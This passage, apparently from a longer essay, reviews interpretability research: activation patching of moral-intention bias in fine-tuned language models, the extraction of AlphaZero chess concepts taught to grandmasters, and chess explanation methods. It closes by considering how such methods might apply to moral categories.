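### Intention, necessity and consent

Care, fairness and the other categories are broad, and classifying a killing under care doesn't establish whether it was justified. None of these studies isolates self-defence. Some of the 80 moral pairs depend on consent, but the main results combine them with pairs about harm, honesty and property.

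Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) study intention, a proper intermediate concept, in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. People infer intention from what someone knew and wanted, and use it to decide how much to blame them. But their judgements of intention also depend on whether a side effect is harmful or beneficial, which psychologists call the Knobe effect. Suppose Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will have some side effect he doesn't care about. People tend to say he caused the side effect intentionally if it is harmful, but are less inclined to say so if it is beneficial, although his state of mind is the same.

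The researchers gave models 80 such stories, half with harmful side effects, and had them rate from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was. The figures are the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for good ones:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.51 | 3.83 |
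| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people showed a difference of 3.15 on some of the same stories. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the effect. The untuned models may also have been barely able to do the task. Their average ratings were all between about 3.5 and 5.6, whatever the side effect, and a model that couldn't use the rating scale would produce much the same numbers.

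They then copied a whole hidden state, at one layer, from the untuned model into the tuned one. At the best layer, the difference fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in the smaller Gemma model. They infer that the effect is located in particular layers. But a hidden state contains everything the earlier layers computed, so the patched model is the untuned model up to that layer and the tuned model after it. The result therefore shows only that the effect depends on what tuning changed in the earlier layers. The copying also lowered Mistral's score by ten percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, though the average loss over four tests was small.

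Raimondi and colleagues treat the effect as a bias to remove, whereas some philosophers think it belongs to the ordinary concept of intention. Either way, people seem to judge the outcome first and let that judgement influence what they say about the intention, which reverses the usual order of inference from facts to intention to blame. A network that learned intention from human answers would learn this too. Someone who then corrected its "intention" score, as a radiologist might correct a "bone spur" score, would be correcting a score that already included part of the moral verdict. Raimondi and colleagues did not ask the models how much Bill was to blame, so their study gives no evidence on whether the models use intention to judge blame.

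The same tools could test necessity. A researcher could write two versions of the story of the woman with the lamp, one with the door behind her locked and one with it open, and copy each head's output from one version to the other. As a control, the researcher could make the same change in a story where nobody attacks anyone and the woman only wants some fresh air. If copying a head's output changed both the verdict on the killing and the answer about compensation, but had no such effect in the control story, that head would be a reasonable place to start looking for the concept.

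## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to people

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted directions from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach the concepts they represent to four of the world's strongest players. This is the fullest attempt to start from an unnamed concept in a network and teach people to use it, whereas researchers who look for care or necessity inside a language model start from a concept that people already have.

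AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 paper by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, reports that probes could still read many human chess concepts from the network's hidden states. So a network can form human concepts without labels from people, at least where it can learn from the results of its own games.

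### From a rejected line of play to a direction

Schut and colleagues were after concepts that people lack. Their search had four steps:

1. Pick positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagree about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on Elo, the chess rating scale, which means it would score about 61% against the weaker one.
2. Run the search, and record the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several that it considered and rejected.
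3. Record the network's hidden state after each move, and find a direction along which the chosen line is ahead of the rejected ones at every step.
4. Look for other positions where the same direction separates the chosen line from a rejected one. These serve as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

In the third step, let h⁺(t) be the hidden state after t moves of the chosen line and h⁻(t) the hidden state after t moves of a rejected one. The program looks for the vector v with the smallest sum |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that

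v·h⁺(t) ≥ v·h⁻(t) for every t.

A vector of zeros would satisfy this condition as printed, so in practice the program has to require some minimum gap. Suppose that the gap is 1, that a hidden state has only two numbers, and that the chosen line differs from the rejected one by (1, 0), (2, −2) and (3, −2) after the first three moves. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1) both meet the minimum gap after every move, but (1, 0) has the smaller sum, so the program selects it. Minimising the sum sets most of the numbers in v to zero, which helps to keep irrelevant information out of the concept. For something to be avoided, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

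AlphaZero's hidden states had 16,384 numbers in each of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched. Even a hundred comparisons would leave countless directions that satisfy them all, and many of those would fit only one position. Finding a direction is therefore easy, and whether it counts as a concept depends on the steps that follow.

### Teaching another network

Schut and colleagues first filtered the directions by testing whether each one's puzzles could teach something to a weaker player. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

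The student learned a concept much faster from that concept's puzzles than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of these puzzles, it reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. But training on the puzzles also improved its play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so part of their advantage may be that they teach chess better in general.

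This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper links that figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so many candidates may have been removed because earlier versions of AlphaZero already chose the moves, not because the lessons failed.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of hidden states varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the first k directions of each set separately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. The paper's percentages work out to 24 of every 1,000 candidates passing the first filter and 17 or 18 passing both.

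"Novel" here means rare in the positions that people reach, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster might know a novel idea well but seldom get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues also have some broader evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. In one of the two layers, the hidden states from its games spanned 8,269 dimensions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human games. The additional dimensions may not correspond to concepts, however.

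### Four champions and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

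| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but it must be at least 0.3, given eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The gain is still fairly large compared with that error, but if scores were as likely to fall as to rise, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

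A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same test. The researchers did make a similar comparison for the network student by also training it on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned mainly to expect strange answers and look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that champions look for non-obvious moves anyway. They call the result a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed.

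Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, so the researchers could easily have added a control by including a few puzzles from a colleague's set in the final test. If a player had improved just as much on concepts they had never studied, the training would have taught AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts.

### A queen for a knight and a bishop

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the advanced pawn weakens the protection of Black's king, which lets White give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. White would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

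The players could discuss individual moves like this in detail. One grandmaster explained that a quiet queen move in another puzzle stopped a knight, protected a pawn and prepared an advance that was "not natural". This player solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and two of four new ones afterwards.

Neither the players nor the researchers stated what the puzzles for a concept had in common. Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces, which would fit much good chess. They admit that the common element is "not immediately clear" and that their explanations may not capture it. They also drew a graph that links the new concept to the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. Those links give a rough idea of what the concept is about, but would not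 help anyone decide whether a new position is an example of it.

The concept is therefore explicit only in that a researcher can identify its direction in the network, and nobody has put it into words. There is good evidence that another network can reuse it, and perhaps people can too. Even if the players did learn something specific, they could show a pupil when it applies only by using the puzzles.

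### New words, shuffled pieces and concepts written as code

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for such concepts. Kim also worked on the chess study. A familiar label such as "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume that a direction in a network means what the word means, whereas an invented label makes clear that they still have to find out what the direction means. Words can also be combined with other words, unlike a set of puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues added a few new words to a language model without changing its weights, including one for the model's own notion of a good answer. They call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable", which is more confident than the test with the grandmasters warrants.

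*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) compares chosen and rejected lines of play, as Schut and colleagues did, but uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that distinguish them. This addresses a limitation Schut and colleagues mention, that they looked for a single concept behind each plan although a plan may involve several. The paper also includes checks for spurious correlations.

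*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. Another strong chess network, rated 2750 Elo, drops towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. Although that network isn't AlphaZero, its drop in strength is a reason to test whether the 13 concepts are general or depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

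*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents BinProp, a method in which a language model proposes each concept as a short program that returns true or false for any position. BinProp keeps a concept if it is true noticeably more often in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't largely duplicate an earlier concept. One of the concepts it kept detects pieces tied down to passive defence. To explain a move, BinProp selects the concepts that best separate the positions that follow that move from those that follow a weaker one.

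Press and Golubev scored the explanations on 24 unseen positions per move. Eight followed the good move and kept its advantage, eight followed the weaker move, and eight began with the good move but lost the advantage later. A concept's score was its lowest accuracy across these three groups. When the language model Claude Fable 5 wrote explanations directly, its concepts averaged 3.1%. With BinProp they averaged 29.6%, the best result of the eight models tested.

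That is a large improvement, but the score is still low. A program that tossed a coin for each position would average about 35%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a real concept is often true of a whole group of similar positions, and a concept that is true of all 24 gets a score of zero. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of their choices, but the uncertainty interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Press and Golubev don't claim that their concepts match the engine's internal reasoning, and a BinProp concept may not be present in the engine even though anyone can read exactly what it means.

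### What would count as winning in ethics

Much of the procedure used on AlphaZero could work on moral cases. When a language model chooses between two verdicts, a researcher could likewise look for a direction that separates the preferred verdict from the rejected one. Suppose a network had learned from lawyers' recent verdicts to distinguish the farmer who fights at night from the cook, before anyone had thought of the concept of "continuous combat function". A dozen well-chosen pairs of cases might be enough for a lawyer to see what the network was responding to and name it.

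The category would be much harder to evaluate than a chess move. AlphaZero's strange moves are worth studying because it wins, and anyone who doubts one of them can play the position out or check it with a different engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes superhuman discoveries to training that rewards successful strategies even when they lack human precedent. Training on moral verdicts, by contrast, counts every departure from the labels as an error, even when the departure is correct, as with the rescue workers labelled "operative". A network trained this way could still learn a better category than its labellers had, but no score would show that it had done so.

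The two filters can't replace such a score. Suppose a network excuses a killing more readily if the killer called the police immediately. Another network could easily learn this category from a few examples, so it would pass the first filter, and it might pass the second if people's own verdicts seldom depended on the call. Passing both wouldn't show whether the call is good evidence that the killer honestly feared an attack or a proxy for being calm and well-spoken. In chess, a winning idea is more valuable if people have missed it, but a moral category that people don't use may be one they have considered and rightly rejected.

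People can also reject a category for reasons unrelated to how well it sorts cases. Critics of the category "unlawful combatant" object that it leaves some people without legal protection. Their concern is how governments would use the category, and a network trained on verdicts about individual cases need not represent such uses.

In one position in the preprint by Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero chose the pawn move g4, which leads to a draw, and a grandmaster rejected it on grounds of "practical play". Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero is trained to play optimally, whereas a human player can take advantage of an opponent who is tired or short of time. The best move against perfect defence may therefore not be the best one against a person. The grandmaster's goal was slightly different from the one AlphaZero was trained for, and AlphaZero's calculations could not show which goal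 was right.

For a moral category, researchers could measure something weaker, namely whether people accept it after reflection. They could teach it to people through examples, let them apply it to new cases, present the best objections, and then ask whether they still wanted to use it. That would be close to the reflection Rawls had in mind, but skilfully chosen examples might lead people to accept a bad category.
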